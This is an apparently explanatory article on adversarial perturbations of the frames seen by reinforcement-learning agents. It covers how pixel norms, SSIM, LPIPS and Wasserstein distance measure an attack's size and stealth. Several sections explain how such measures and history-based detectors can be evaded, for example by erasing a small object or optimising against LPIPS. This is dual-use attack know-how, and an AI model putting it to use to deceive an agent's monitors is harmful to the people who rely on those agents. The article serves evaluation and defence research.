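# Measuring the size and stealth of adversarial attacks on image sequences seen by acting agents

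## Agents that act on images, and attacks on what they see

An adversarial attack on an image sequence deliberately alters the images an automated agent uses to decide what to do. The agent may be a driving program that works from a camera, a robot arm, or a program that plays a video game from the screen. The attacker intercepts the images before they reach the agent and changes them one after another, often by very little, so that the agent steers or stops at the wrong moment. Researchers studying such an attack have to measure how much harm it does and how hard it is to notice. Harm is fairly easy to measure because these agents act to earn a score. To measure how noticeable the changes are, researchers use half a dozen methods, from simple pixel differences to comparisons inside a neural network, which often give conflicting results.

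### The agent and its score

Most agents in this literature come from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces its attack with the example of a car nearing a crosswalk with a pedestrian on it. At each time step, the camera delivers a frame and the driving program picks an action, such as "brake" or "drive on". The car then slows down or comes closer, the pedestrian takes another step, and the next frame shows the result.

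The program's policy, written π, is the rule that turns what it sees into an action. Suppose the designers give one point for each metre of progress and take away 100 points for hitting somebody, which also ends the drive. The return is the total reward the agent collects in one episode, here one drive. The action value, Q(s, a), is the expected return from situation s onward if the agent takes action a now and follows its policy afterwards. With 20 metres of road left and the pedestrian 10 metres ahead, braking and then continuing has a value of 20, while driving on has a value of 10 − 100 = −90. Learning algorithms usually multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, with γ slightly below 1, so that nearer rewards count more, but published scores are often plain sums. A common type of agent, the deep Q-network (DQN), estimates Q with a neural network and takes the action with the highest estimate.

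One frame does not show which way a pedestrian is walking, so many agents receive several at once. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) gave their game-playing agents the last four frames in grey, each 84 by 84 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1. Each decision therefore uses 28,224 numbers, and an altered frame stays in the input for four decisions. Using several frames also limits an attacker who controls only the camera feed. As Tekgul, Wang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, the agent may already hold clean copies of the earlier frames in its memory, which such an attacker cannot change.

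Researchers do much of this measuring in old Atari games, where they can easily alter every frame. They often use Freeway, in which the player walks a chicken across lanes of traffic and the return is the game score. Sun and colleagues report an average return of 34.1 for a DQN agent that is not under attack.

### Changing the frame but not the world

In an observation attack, the attacker changes only the frame that reaches the agent. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gave the standard formal description of this setting. When the environment is in state s, the attacker shows the agent ν(s) instead. The agent draws its action from π(a | ν(s)), but the environment's next state depends on that action and the true state s. *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector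 Quantization* (Luu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an attacker who alters a robot's camera image while the object in front of the robot stays where it was.

The loss from one deceived decision is therefore Q(s, π(s)) − Q(s, π(ν(s))), where both action values refer to the true situation s. In the crosswalk example, the loss is 20 − (−90) = 110 points.

Zhang and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the damage. The expected loss under the worst permitted attack is at most a constant times the largest gap that any permitted alteration can cause between the agent's action probabilities on the true and altered inputs. They measure the gap by total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 1. The constant is 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] times the largest single reward. At γ = 0.99 that is about 19,800 times the largest reward, but two discounted returns can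 differ by at most 200 times that reward, so the limit is informative only when the gap stays below about one percentage point. The limit depends on pixels only through which alterations are permitted, because an attack does harm only by changing the agent's choice of action.

Some such list is necessary because an attacker who may show the agent anything makes the problem trivial. Researchers usually define the list with a perturbation budget, most commonly a limit ε on how far any pixel may differ from its true value. Ordinary digital images store brightness in 256 levels, from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each pixel by up to eight levels.

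### A budget from image classification

The first attacks on game-playing agents took their method and their budget, a limit on the size of the change, from work on image classifiers. That work had shown from 2013 on that tiny changes to a photograph can make a neural network name the wrong object, and a limit on a pixel norm became the customary stand-in for "people will not see it". In January 2017, Behzadan and Munir showed in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* that DQN agents share this weakness. In February, Huang and colleagues applied a fast technique from image classification that shifts every pixel by ε in whichever direction most disturbs the network's output. They limited the size of the change to make it "less noticeable to a human observer". Kos and Song used budgets of 0.001 and 0.005 in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*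 (2017).

A budget of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness level, so visibility is hardly a concern, and saving the frame as an ordinary 8-bit image removes the change. Huang and colleagues found that a change this small still cut the agent's score by half or more in many of their tests.

The transfer from classifiers to agents worked less well in other respects. As Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) noted in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, an agent's frames depend on one another and its actions shape later frames. An attack succeeds by reducing the agent's reward, which a single wrong action may not do. The attacker can also choose when to act, and an episode of L steps allows 2^L choices of which steps to attack. Lin and colleagues argued that altering every step is more likely to be detected. In five Atari games, they attacked only when the agent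 strongly preferred one action over another, and reduced its reward as much as a constant attack did with a quarter as many alterations. A limit on the change to each frame does not measure how many frames are changed.

The choice of norm matters as much as the value of ε. Huang and colleagues also tried limiting the sum of all pixel changes to the total that the per-pixel limit would permit. With 28,224 inputs and ε = 0.001, that total is about 28, enough to turn 28 pixels from black to white. In Pong, the best attack under this limit was to paint a false ball below the real one. Depending on the norm, the same ε can therefore permit pixel changes too small for any screen to display or a new object in the scene. Sun and colleagues' claim that norm-limited attacks can barely change what an image depicts does not hold for every norm, though it fits the per-pixel limit they tested, under which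 the pedestrians at their crosswalk stayed where they were even at 15/255.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) criticized the budget from within the classification field. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, they observed that shifting an image sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to a person but a large one in any pixel norm, and that images at the same distance from an original can look very different from one another. They also searched for a real product or service where an attacker would need the altered input to be indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling case. An attacker usually needs only an input that doesn't arouse suspicion.

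For classifiers, the perturbation budget also keeps the correct answer from changing. A cat picture whose pixels have shifted by a few levels is still a cat picture, so a network that now answers "dog" is wrong. If the attacker paints out the cat, "no cat" becomes the right answer and the attack has achieved nothing. An agent's correct action, however, depends on the world rather than the image. If an attacker paints a pedestrian out of the camera frame, the car should still brake. Attackers of agents can therefore gain from changing what an image shows, and a measure built to certify small changes may miss such attacks.

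### Who is looking

Whether an alteration is noticeable depends on what the observer has to compare it with. Engineers who assess image quality settled on a similar division long ago. Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, distinguish full-reference methods, which have the complete original image; reduced-reference methods, which have some features of it; and no-reference methods, which have only the image under test. For an agent under attack the useful positions are these:

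- The **reference observer** holds the true frame and can lay the altered one beside it.
- The **history observer** holds the earlier frames, and usually a record of the agent's own actions, but no true copy of the present frame.
- The **single-frame observer** has the present frame and a general knowledge of what normal frames look like.

SSIM, introduced by Wang and colleagues, compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows of two images. LPIPS compares two images by the activity they cause inside a neural network. When researchers compute either measure between the altered frame and the true frame, they take the position of the reference observer. The attacker is also in that position in the setting of Sun and colleagues, because it sees every true frame as it arises. But Sun and colleagues state that the attacked agent cannot compute SSIM or LPIPS against the true frame while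 it is running. A high SSIM score is therefore evidence about what a person with both images would see, but little evidence about what the agent could have detected.

The agent can itself be a history observer, checking for attacks using its own past observations and actions. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes a detector that predicts the current frame from earlier frames and actions. It runs the policy on both the predicted frame and the received one, and flags an attack if the action probabilities differ greatly. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) likewise assumes a victim that tests only its own record of observations and actions. The earlier frames in that record may also be false. The foresight detector tolerates this as long as the attacker has aimed the changes at the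 policy and knows nothing of the predictor, as the 2017 paper assumes.

The baselines for the foresight detector included single-frame methods such as an autoencoder, which learns to compress and redraw normal frames and redraws abnormal ones badly. Such a detector can catch visible grain, but it does not flag a realistic image of an empty crosswalk, because empty crosswalks are normal.

The table shows what each observer could in principle notice when someone tampers with the crosswalk scene. Sun and colleagues built attacks of the last two kinds, called SHIFT-O and SHIFT-I.

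| Alteration | Reference observer | History observer | Single-frame observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise of up to 1/255 per pixel | Only by subtracting the two frames | Hardly, by eye | Hardly, by eye |
| Noise of up to 15/255 per pixel | Yes | Yes | Yes, as grain |
| The pedestrian vanishes from one frame to the next | Yes | Yes, because people do not vanish | No |
| An invented drive in which the car has already passed the crosswalk | At once | No, if each frame follows from the last | No |

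In practice, these positions overlap. A safety driver who looks through the windscreen is somewhat like a reference observer. A radar that reports an obstacle ahead gives the car what Wang and colleagues call a reduced reference. That would be enough to expose the invented drive because, as Sun and colleagues concede, a single observation of the true state reveals it.

Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *PGN*, consider a bystander who sees the agent's actions but not the frames, and who grows suspicious when the paddle in Pong keeps moving away from the ball. They measure stealth by the share of steps at which the agent acts as it would have without the attack (one minus the deviation rate), and they consider this more important than image quality. They also interpret a very high share as a sign that the attack hardly works. The timed attacks on Atari agents are evidence against this interpretation,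 because a few wrong actions at the right moments reduced those agents' reward as much as constant interference did.

### Four questions in one word

Sun and colleagues call their attacks stealthier than earlier ones based on four measures: reconstruction error, Wasserstein-1 distance, LPIPS and SSIM. They carefully assign the measures to different properties, but many readers will remember only the word "stealthier", which covers at least four separate questions.

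*How large is the change?* Pixel norms answer this exactly, and need no observer.

How visible a change is depends on the viewer and the conditions. Gilmer and colleagues name the time available and the motivation to look for differences. Wang and colleagues add that people score the same image differently under different instructions, and that a clearly visible change, such as a brighter picture overall, may not seem like a defect to anyone. To collect the human judgments behind LPIPS, Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, showed people a small patch of an image with two distorted versions and asked which version was closer to the original. Each answer took about three seconds. A person supervising a live camera feed has no original beside it and no pause in which to compare.

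A frame can pass every test on its own and still not follow plausibly from the one before. Tekgul and colleagues exclude attacks that swap one video frame for another because they consider them easy to detect. That is true for an observer who sees the earlier frames, but one who sees only the current frame would find nothing wrong with a genuine frame from the wrong moment. An attack's size is also a poor guide to whether the sequence is plausible. Franzmeyer and colleagues show that an attack with a large budget can leave the statistics of the victim's observations unchanged.

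None of the usual measures directly tests whether an attack alters the meaning of an image. LPIPS draws on people's judgments of patches only 64 by 64 pixels, a size chosen partly to keep high-level meaning out of those judgments, which was sensible for judging distortions. The deviation rate records whether the agent reacts differently, which is an unreliable sign of whether the meaning has changed. Noise can flip an action while the frame still plainly shows a pedestrian, and removing a parked car from the far side of the road changes what the frame depicts without changing what the driver should do.

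## Comparing one altered frame with the true frame

A reference observer can reduce the difference between the true and altered frames to a single number. Papers on attacks against agents mostly use pixel norms, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), SSIM and LPIPS. Each measure starts from local differences and then adds them up, averages them or takes the largest. The way these differences are combined strongly affects which alterations count as small.

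For example, a greyscale game frame might have 84 by 84 pixels (7,056 in all), with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and show a ball two pixels high and four wide, of brightness 0.9, on a plain field of brightness 0.3. One attacker paints over the ball in the colour of the field, which changes eight pixels by 0.6 each and leaves the program playing the game with no ball to hit. Another attacker moves the brightness of every pixel up or down at random by 15/255 (about 0.059), but anyone can still see the ball through the noise.

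### Pixel norms and PSNR

If dᵢ is the change in pixel i, the usual norms are these:

- **L0** counts the pixels that changed at all, from 0 to 7,056.
- **L1** adds up the sizes of the changes, Σ|dᵢ|, and also runs from 0 to 7,056 here.
- **L2** is the root of the summed squares, √Σdᵢ². Squaring gives large changes extra weight. The maximum is 84, for a black frame turned white.
- **L∞** is the largest single change, max|dᵢ|, from 0 to 1.

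The mean squared error (MSE) is the squared L2 distance divided by the number of pixels. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts the MSE on a logarithmic scale, 10 log₁₀(R²/MSE), where R is the range of brightness (1 here, 255 for ordinary 8-bit images). A higher PSNR means more similar images. Identical images have an infinite PSNR, and an all-black image compared with an all-white one has a PSNR of 0 decibels (dB). Halving every pixel's change adds about 6 dB.

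Erasing the ball gives an L∞ of 0.6, an L2 of 0.6 × √8 = 1.70, an MSE of 8 × 0.36/7,056 = 0.00041 and a PSNR of 33.9 dB. The noise gives an L∞ of 0.059, an L2 of 4.94 and a PSNR of 24.6 dB. Erasing the ball is about ten times larger than the noise by L∞, but the noise is nearly three times larger by L2 and 882 times larger by L0.

The example frame also shows how much a budget depends on its norm. If no pixel may change by more than 8/255, the L2 norm of the whole change can still reach 84 × 8/255 = 2.64. An attacker with an L2 budget of 2.64 could erase the ball without using the whole budget, even though this changes the ball's pixels by nineteen times the per-pixel limit. Erasing the ball has the same L2 norm as changing every pixel in the frame by five brightness levels.

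Differences in brightness scale also cause confusion. Compared with their values on a scale from 0 to 1, L1, L2 and L∞ are 255 times larger on a scale from 0 to 255, and twice as large on the scale from −1 to 1 that many programs use. L2 is twice as large for a stack of four equally altered frames as for a single frame, while L∞ and PSNR stay the same.

In *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, Borji (2022) objects that pixel norms treat all pixels alike, although edges and salient regions matter more to a viewer. Removing an important edge can be a small change under any of these norms.

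L2 and PSNR mislead in the opposite way for the one-pixel shift that Gilmer and colleagues described, because they overstate how visible it is. Suppose a frame contains a single vertical edge of contrast 0.6 from top to bottom, like the border of a road. Shifting the frame sideways by one pixel changes a column of 84 pixels by 0.6 each, which gives an L2 of 5.50 and a PSNR of 23.7 dB. Both figures indicate a larger change than the visible grain, and the MSE is more than ten times that of the erased ball. Slight rotations, which Borji also mentions, cause the same kind of error, because rotating the frame one degree about its centre moves the corners by about one pixel.

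People rarely notice a one-pixel shift. Ghildyal and Liu (2022), in *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric*, showed 30 participants pairs of 256-pixel-square photographs side by side. Participants called the two images the same in 80.7% of responses when one was shifted by a pixel, and in 93.3% when the images were identical. One pixel is a larger fraction of an 84-pixel game frame, so the shift may be easier to see when that frame is enlarged.

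### SSIM and its windows

Wang and colleagues designed SSIM because images with equal pixel error can look very different. They altered a photograph of a boat in five ways, each with an MSE of 210 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, or a PSNR of about 24.9 dB. The SSIM scores were 0.990 for brightening, 0.917 for contrast stretching, 0.775 for speckled noise, 0.705 for blur and 0.695 for heavy JPEG compression. They argued that a simple rescaling almost undoes the first two changes, whereas blur and compression permanently destroy detail.

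SSIM compares a small window of the true frame with the window at the same place in the altered frame. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be the mean brightness in the two windows, σ₁ and σ₂ their standard deviations, and σ₁₂ their covariance, which is high when bright and dark pixels fall in the same places. The score is the product of three factors:

- brightness: (2μ₁μ₂ + C₁) / (μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁)
- contrast: (2σ₁σ₂ + C₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂)
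- pattern: (σ₁₂ + C₃) / (σ₁σ₂ + C₃)

The constants keep the divisions stable in dark or flat areas. The usual choices are C₁ = (0.01R)², C₂ = (0.03R)² and C₃ = C₂/2, so for brightness from 0 to 1, C₁ is 0.0001 and C₂ is 0.0009. *DSSIM* (2022) notes that Wang and colleagues called these values "somewhat arbitrary". With this C₃, the contrast and pattern terms combine into one fraction, (2σ₁₂ + C₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂).

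Programs compute SSIM by sliding a window across the image and averaging the local scores, as *Image Thresholding* (2026) explains, although papers often print the formula as if it applied to the whole image at once. The result is 1 for identical images, near 0 for unrelated ones, and close to −1 for a strong pattern and its negative. *Understanding SSIM* (2020), a critical study of the index, treats 0.99 or more as the usual sign that two images are indistinguishable.

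The original window is 11 by 11 pixels and gives more weight to its centre. Lightning AI's *Structural Similarity Index Measure (SSIM)* uses it by default. Plain windows of 7 by 7 pixels are also common and are easier to count. Such a window fits into the game frame at 78 × 78 = 6,084 places but touches the ball at only (2 + 6) × (4 + 6) = 80. If the local score were 0 at those 80 places and 1 everywhere else, the average would still be 6,004/6,084 = 0.987.

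The real local scores are almost that low. Once the ball is gone, the altered window is flat, so σ₂ and σ₁₂ are zero and the merged fraction becomes 0.0009/(σ₁² + 0.0009). This is about 0.11 for a window that held one pixel of the ball and 0.02 for a window that held all eight. The mean is still 0.987 because the ball touches only 168 of the 5,476 positions of the 11-by-11 window. Even if all 168 scored zero, the mean would be 0.969.

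The ball's position also affects the score. Many programs leave out windows that would extend past the border, which, as *DSSIM* notes, can reduce the emphasis on pixels near the edges. A ball in the corner touches only eight 7-by-7 windows, and erasing it leaves a mean of 0.999. An object of the same size affects the mean even less in a larger image. A pedestrian 20 pixels wide and 50 tall, in a camera image of 1,280 by 720, touches 0.16% of the windows. If the local score drops to zero in all of them, the mean is still 0.998.

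### Noise on flat graphics

Noise on a plain background has the opposite effect on SSIM. In a flat area σ₁ is zero, so noise of size ε gives a local score of about 0.0009/(ε² + 0.0009). The score is about 0.2 for noise of 15/255, 0.5 for 8/255 and 0.98 for 1/255. Where the true frame has texture with a standard deviation of 0.2, noise of 15/255 still scores 0.96. People see grain more easily on a plain wall than on gravel, and Venkataramanan, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity*, show that the contrast factor imitates this by responding to relative rather than absolute change. But game screens are mostly flat areas, so a grainy one can score far below the 0.695 of the badly compressed boat.

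The table gives the readings for the example frame, with 7-by-7 windows for SSIM.

| Alteration | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ | PSNR (dB) | Mean SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball erased | 8 | 4.8 | 1.70 | 0.60 | 33.9 | 0.987 |
| Ball moved to a distant place | 16 | 9.6 | 2.40 | 0.60 | 30.9 | 0.975 |
| Noise of ±1/255 | 7,056 | 27.7 | 0.33 | 0.004 | 48.1 | about 0.98 |
| Noise of ±8/255 | 7,056 | 221 | 2.64 | 0.031 | 30.1 | about 0.5 |
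| Noise of ±15/255 | 7,056 | 415 | 4.94 | 0.059 | 24.6 | about 0.2 |
| Whole frame brighter by 15/255 | 7,056 | 415 | 4.94 | 0.059 | 24.6 | about 0.98 |

Mean SSIM gives a frame with the ball erased about the same score as a frame with noise of a single brightness step, which hardly anyone could see on a screen. Averaging over the image gives little weight to a small object on which the whole game depends, and the flat background exaggerates noise that leaves the game readable. Erasing eight equally bright pixels from the scoreboard would give much the same readings as erasing the ball. Moving the ball farther also makes no difference once its old and new positions are too far apart for one window to cover both.

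The last two rows have the same pixel errors and differ only in whether the changes all go in one direction. *Structural similarity index*, a page in the documentation of the image library scikit-image, shows the same contrast with a photograph of a cameraman. Shifting the frame with a single vertical edge by one pixel also lowers its mean SSIM, to about 0.95, well below the value for the erased ball.

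Black backgrounds, common in Atari games, distort the score further. Brightening a black image to 2/255 reduces the brightness factor to about 0.62, although *Understanding SSIM* notes that the difference is hard to see. The same two-level change between 253/255 and white leaves the factor almost at 1. Brightening the black image to 26/255 reduces it nearly to zero. Adding noise of 15/255 to a black background gives a local SSIM of about 0.05, with half of the pixels staying black because they cannot go any lower.

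Supporters of the brightness factor cite Weber's law, the finding that a just noticeable change is proportional to the background level. Venkataramanan and colleagues show that the factor depends almost entirely on relative change where μ₁² is much larger than C₁, a condition that fails near black. *Understanding SSIM* raises the more basic objection that the law describes a spot against its surroundings in one scene, which is a different task from comparing two separate images. The paper also notes that SSIM is closely related to MSE, the error it was meant to replace. Within a window, MSE equals σ₁² + σ₂² − 2σ₁₂ + (μ₁ − μ₂)². SSIM rearranges the same five quantities and scales them by local brightness and contrast.

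A change of colour can leave SSIM unaffected, because programs commonly convert colour images to grey before computing it, with weights of roughly 0.30 for red, 0.58 for green and 0.11 for blue. Under those weights, a red traffic light at full brightness and a green one at about half brightness have the same grey value, so an attacker could swap one for the other and leave SSIM at 1. *Understanding SSIM* shows pairs of plainly different colours that score about 0.99, and advises against using SSIM on colour images.

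Even an honest comparison of SSIM scores from two papers can mislead, because programs compute SSIM differently. Venkataramanan and colleagues compared about a dozen public versions and called SSIM a "bendable ruler". Some versions use square windows and others weighted ones, some shrink large images first, and some pad the image beyond its border. For game frames, the most important difference is the assumed brightness range. If a program assumes a range of 255 for a frame with values from 0 to 1, C₂ becomes 58.5, which is much larger than the other terms in the formula, and the noise of 15/255 would score 0.9999.

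Papers could partly fix this dilution simply by publishing the lowest local SSIM score beside the mean. Before averaging, SSIM is a map with one score for each position, and Venkataramanan and colleagues recommend such maps for locating distortions. The lowest score in the map is about 0.02 for the erased ball and roughly 0.2 for the noise, which reverses the order given by the mean. Readers could then see that something small had vanished, though not whether the missing object mattered.

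### LPIPS

For LPIPS, Zhang and colleagues took networks trained to name the objects in photographs, chiefly AlexNet, VGG and SqueezeNet. Each layer of such a network is a coarse grid laid over the image. At every grid position it holds a list of activations, one for each visual feature, or channel, that the layer has learned to respond to. The calculation has five steps:

1. Run both images through the network and record the activations in several layers, five in the case of AlexNet and VGG.
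2. At each position, scale the list of activations to length 1, so that only the mix of features counts and not its overall strength.
3. Subtract the two lists, multiply each channel by a fixed weight, and add up the squares.
4. Average over all positions in the layer.
5. Add the results for the layers.

The distance between the two images is d = Σₗ (1/HₗWₗ) Σₚ ‖wₗ ⊙ (aₗₚ − bₗₚ)‖², where aₗₚ and bₗₚ are their scaled lists of channel activations at position p of layer l, Hₗ and Wₗ are the height and width of the layer's grid, wₗ holds the channel weights, and ⊙ multiplies channel by channel. Identical images score 0. With all weights at 1 and no negative activations, each layer can contribute at most 2, so the maximum for five layers is 10. Measured averages for altered Atari frames are much lower, between about 0.01 and 0.6 in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining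 Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023).

"LPIPS" also refers to more than one scale. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) leaves out the learned weights and takes the square root of the total, so 0.5 on its scale corresponds to 0.25 in the formula above with all weights set to 1. The choice of network changes the values too, so an LPIPS value is hard to interpret unless the version is stated.

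Step 4 reintroduces the spatial average. AlexNet's first layer processes patches of 11 by 11 pixels, spaced four pixels apart, which gives a 20 by 20 grid on the game frame. The ball falls inside only 9 to 12 of those 400 patches. Deeper layers draw on much larger areas, so an erased ball can affect a greater share of their positions. The size of that effect depends on what the network has learned, so unlike the readings in the table, it can't be calculated by hand.

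### Photographs and game frames

The weights in step 3 are fitted to people's judgments of small image patches, which Zhang and colleagues collected. They cut the patches from 5,000 colour photographs and damaged them with noise, blur, colour shifts, small warps, compression and the typical errors of image-processing networks. None of these kinds of damage removed or added an object. In the standard version, they kept the network fixed and adjusted only the channel weights (1,472 for VGG) so that the distances matched people's choices as closely as possible.

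Korkmaz justifies using LPIPS on Atari frames by its agreement with human judgment, citing Zhang and colleagues, who tested it on photographs. LPIPS agreed with human judgment clearly better than SSIM did in those tests, but this doesn't show that its weights suit a few white rectangles on a plain background. A grey Atari frame has little texture and is mostly a single shade. It also has no colour, while AlexNet and VGG expect three colour channels, so a program has to copy the grey picture into all three.

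A result from the original study suggests caution in applying the metric to game frames. Zhang and colleagues fitted one version of the network to human judgments in full, and another only in its channel weights. The fully fitted version agreed better with people on the artificial distortions it had trained on, but worse on the output of real image-processing programs. Both sets of test images were photographs, and a game frame differs much more from the training patches than either set does.

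### Fooling the measure

A neural network used as a distance measure is open to the same attacks as the agent. Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (2019), in *E-LPIPS*, argue that the distance should be large when people see a large difference and small when they see hardly any. They then attacked LPIPS and made it fail both requirements.

The first test measured the LPIPS distance between a photograph and a copy with a little noise added. An optimiser then moved the original photograph towards a completely different one without exceeding that LPIPS distance. Over 30 photographs, using the VGG version of LPIPS, the optimised images were on average 16 times as far from the originals in L2 distance as the noisy copies were. They looked very different from the originals, although their LPIPS distance was no greater than that of the noisy copies.

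The second test kept the pixel change small and maximized LPIPS. With VGG, the distance between two nearly identical images rose to 3.1 times the average distance between unrelated photographs in the collection. Kettunen and colleagues traced both failures to extremely uneven sensitivity. They estimated that, around a typical image, LPIPS rises about 112 million times more steeply in its most sensitive direction than in its least sensitive one. An attacker can therefore move an image a long way in the insensitive directions while barely raising LPIPS.

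The first failure is more serious for claims of stealth. If an attacker's program searches for images with a low LPIPS, a low reported LPIPS shows only that the search succeeded. An independent measure or a human viewer would have to confirm that the change is hard to see. Laidlaw and colleagues were more favourable. They used their version of LPIPS as a perturbation budget and found that it tracked how visible people considered seven kinds of adversarial change. Both findings can hold, because a measure can rank familiar kinds of damage well and still fail on images that a program has built to exploit it. Laidlaw and colleagues also distinguish attacks whose LPIPS is computed with the victim network from attacks whose LPIPS is computed with a separate network.

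Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, repeated the second kind of test on a larger scale. They selected 12,227 cases in which every human judge had picked the same one of two damaged images as closer to the original. They then altered the closer image to make the measure rate the other one as closer. Their main attack changed no pixel by more than about four brightness levels out of 255. Among cases where the measure's ranking had originally matched the judges' choice, the attack reversed the ranking in 24% for L2, 54% for SSIM and 78% for LPIPS with AlexNet. Changing a single pixel reversed 82% of LPIPS rankings but only 18% of SSIM rankings.

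These reversals are false alarms, because LPIPS rose although the picture looked the same. They do not by themselves cast doubt on a low LPIPS reading. The authors checked by eye that their changes were invisible, but did not ask a panel of viewers. Still, the experiment shows that LPIPS can be only loosely related to what is on the screen, even when nobody has changed the content.

### Sturdier measures

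Several groups have tried to repair or replace LPIPS. Kettunen and colleagues proposed E-LPIPS, which applies the same random shift, flip, brightness change and reduction in size to both images, computes LPIPS, and averages the results over many repetitions. An attacker then has to fool all these versions at once. In the first test, a photograph could move only 3 times as far as the noisy copy under E-LPIPS, compared with 16 times under LPIPS, and the two metrics agreed with human judgments about equally well. Kettunen and colleagues recommend at least 300 repetitions for a precise reading, which requires considerable computation to score every frame of a long game.

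*An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (Bhardwaj, Ballé and colleagues, 2020) introduces the Perceptual Information Metric (PIM), which is trained without human judgments on pairs of video frames 1/30 of a second apart. Training rewards the network for keeping what the two frames have in common and discarding the rest, on the theory that people also pay little attention to details that don't last. This makes PIM very tolerant of small shifts. The principle is awkward for judging attacks on agents, though, because a Pong player needs to know how the ball moves between neighbouring frames.

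In 2022, Ghildyal and Liu changed the architecture of LPIPS to make it less sensitive to small shifts. They also counted how often shifting two damaged copies of an image by one pixel changed which copy a measure rated closer to the original. The table combines these counts, for images 64 pixels wide, with results from their 2023 study. The last column covers an attack that they designed against LPIPS alone and then tried unchanged on the other measures.

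| Measure | Verdicts reversed by a one-pixel shift | Reversed by a direct attack | Reversed by the attack designed for LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 12.3% | 24% | 12% |
| SSIM | 13.1% | 54% | 26% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 6.8% | 78% | target of the attack |
| DISTS, which compares texture and structure | 5.6% | 21% | 33% |
| E-LPIPS | 8.7% | not tested | 33% |
| PIM, simpler version | 1.6% | not tested | 39% |
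| Shift-tolerant LPIPS (AlexNet) | 3.5% | not tested | 13% |

No measure is best throughout. PIM is the most stable under shifts but the most vulnerable to the borrowed attack. The shift-tolerant LPIPS does well in both columns for which it has figures. Image size also affects stability. At 256 pixels, a one-pixel shift reversed only 3.2% of SSIM's results and 2.8% of LPIPS's. Game frames of 84 pixels are much closer in size to the small format, where the measures are less stable.

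A measure that tolerates shifts can miss an effective attack. Korkmaz found that shifting the whole picture by one or two pixels was enough to ruin the scores of Atari agents. *Understanding SSIM* discusses an older shift-tolerant variant of SSIM and remarks that the tolerance is probably unwelcome for computer-generated images, since a game designer usually wants every edge exactly in place. An agent that has to hit a ball with a paddle needs the same precision.

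Other researchers doubt that the deep network is necessary. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) computes a set of numbers for each pixel by linear prediction, without a network pre-trained to classify photographs, and compares two images by the differences between these numbers. The metric averages over all pixels, so a change to a small object has little effect on the score, much as with SSIM.

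*R-LPIPS* (2023) keeps the deep features of LPIPS and makes the measure more robust to adversarial changes. Changing the network does not seem to be enough on its own, since Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *LipSim*, successfully attacked a leading measure built on transformers, a newer kind of network. Their replacement uses a network whose output is mathematically guaranteed to move no further than the L2 size of the change to its input, so an invisible alteration cannot greatly increase the distance.

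That guarantee protects against false alarms by bounding the measure with a pixel norm. In the example frame, the L2 norm of the change is 1.70 for erasing the ball and 4.94 for adding the noise. The network's output can therefore move by at most 1.70 when the ball is erased, but by up to 4.94 when the noise is added, even though the noise leaves the ball plainly visible.

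## Comparing frames over time

An agent under attack cannot compare what it sees with the true frame, but an object that jumps or disappears between two frames may still reveal the attack. Sun and colleagues measure such breaks with the Wasserstein-1 distance between consecutive altered frames. Other researchers measure how the perturbation (the altered frame minus the true one) changes from step to step. Both methods produce a value for every step, and how a paper combines hundreds of these values into one number can determine which attack looks stealthiest.

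### The Wasserstein-1 distance

The Wasserstein-1 distance treats two distributions as two arrangements of the same amount of sand. It is the least work needed to turn one arrangement into the other, where work means the amount moved times the distance it travels. Let pᵢ be the mass at place i in the first arrangement, qⱼ the mass at place j in the second, and Dᵢⱼ the distance between the two places. A transport plan T specifies how much mass Tᵢⱼ goes from i to j. Then

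W₁ = min Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ Dᵢⱼ,

where the minimum runs over all plans that take exactly pᵢ away from each place i and deliver exactly qⱼ to each place j.

For example, suppose a strip of five pixels with brightness 3, 0, 0, 1, 0 must become 1, 2, 0, 0, 1. The plan with the least movement sends two units from the first pixel to the second and one unit from the fourth to the fifth. Each of these three units moves one pixel, so the distance is 3, or 0.75 pixels per unit when averaged over all four units of brightness. A less efficient plan could send one unit from the first pixel to the fifth, one from the first to the second and one from the fourth to the second, for a total of 4 + 1 + 2 = 7.

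On a line, running totals provide a shortcut. The running totals of the two strips are 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 1, 3, 3, 3, 4. They differ by 2, 0, 0, 1, 0, which adds up to 3. This shortcut does not work for two-dimensional images.

### A budget for still images

*Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (Wong, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019) introduced the Wasserstein distance to attacks on image classifiers, using it instead of a pixel norm to set the perturbation budget between the original and altered images.

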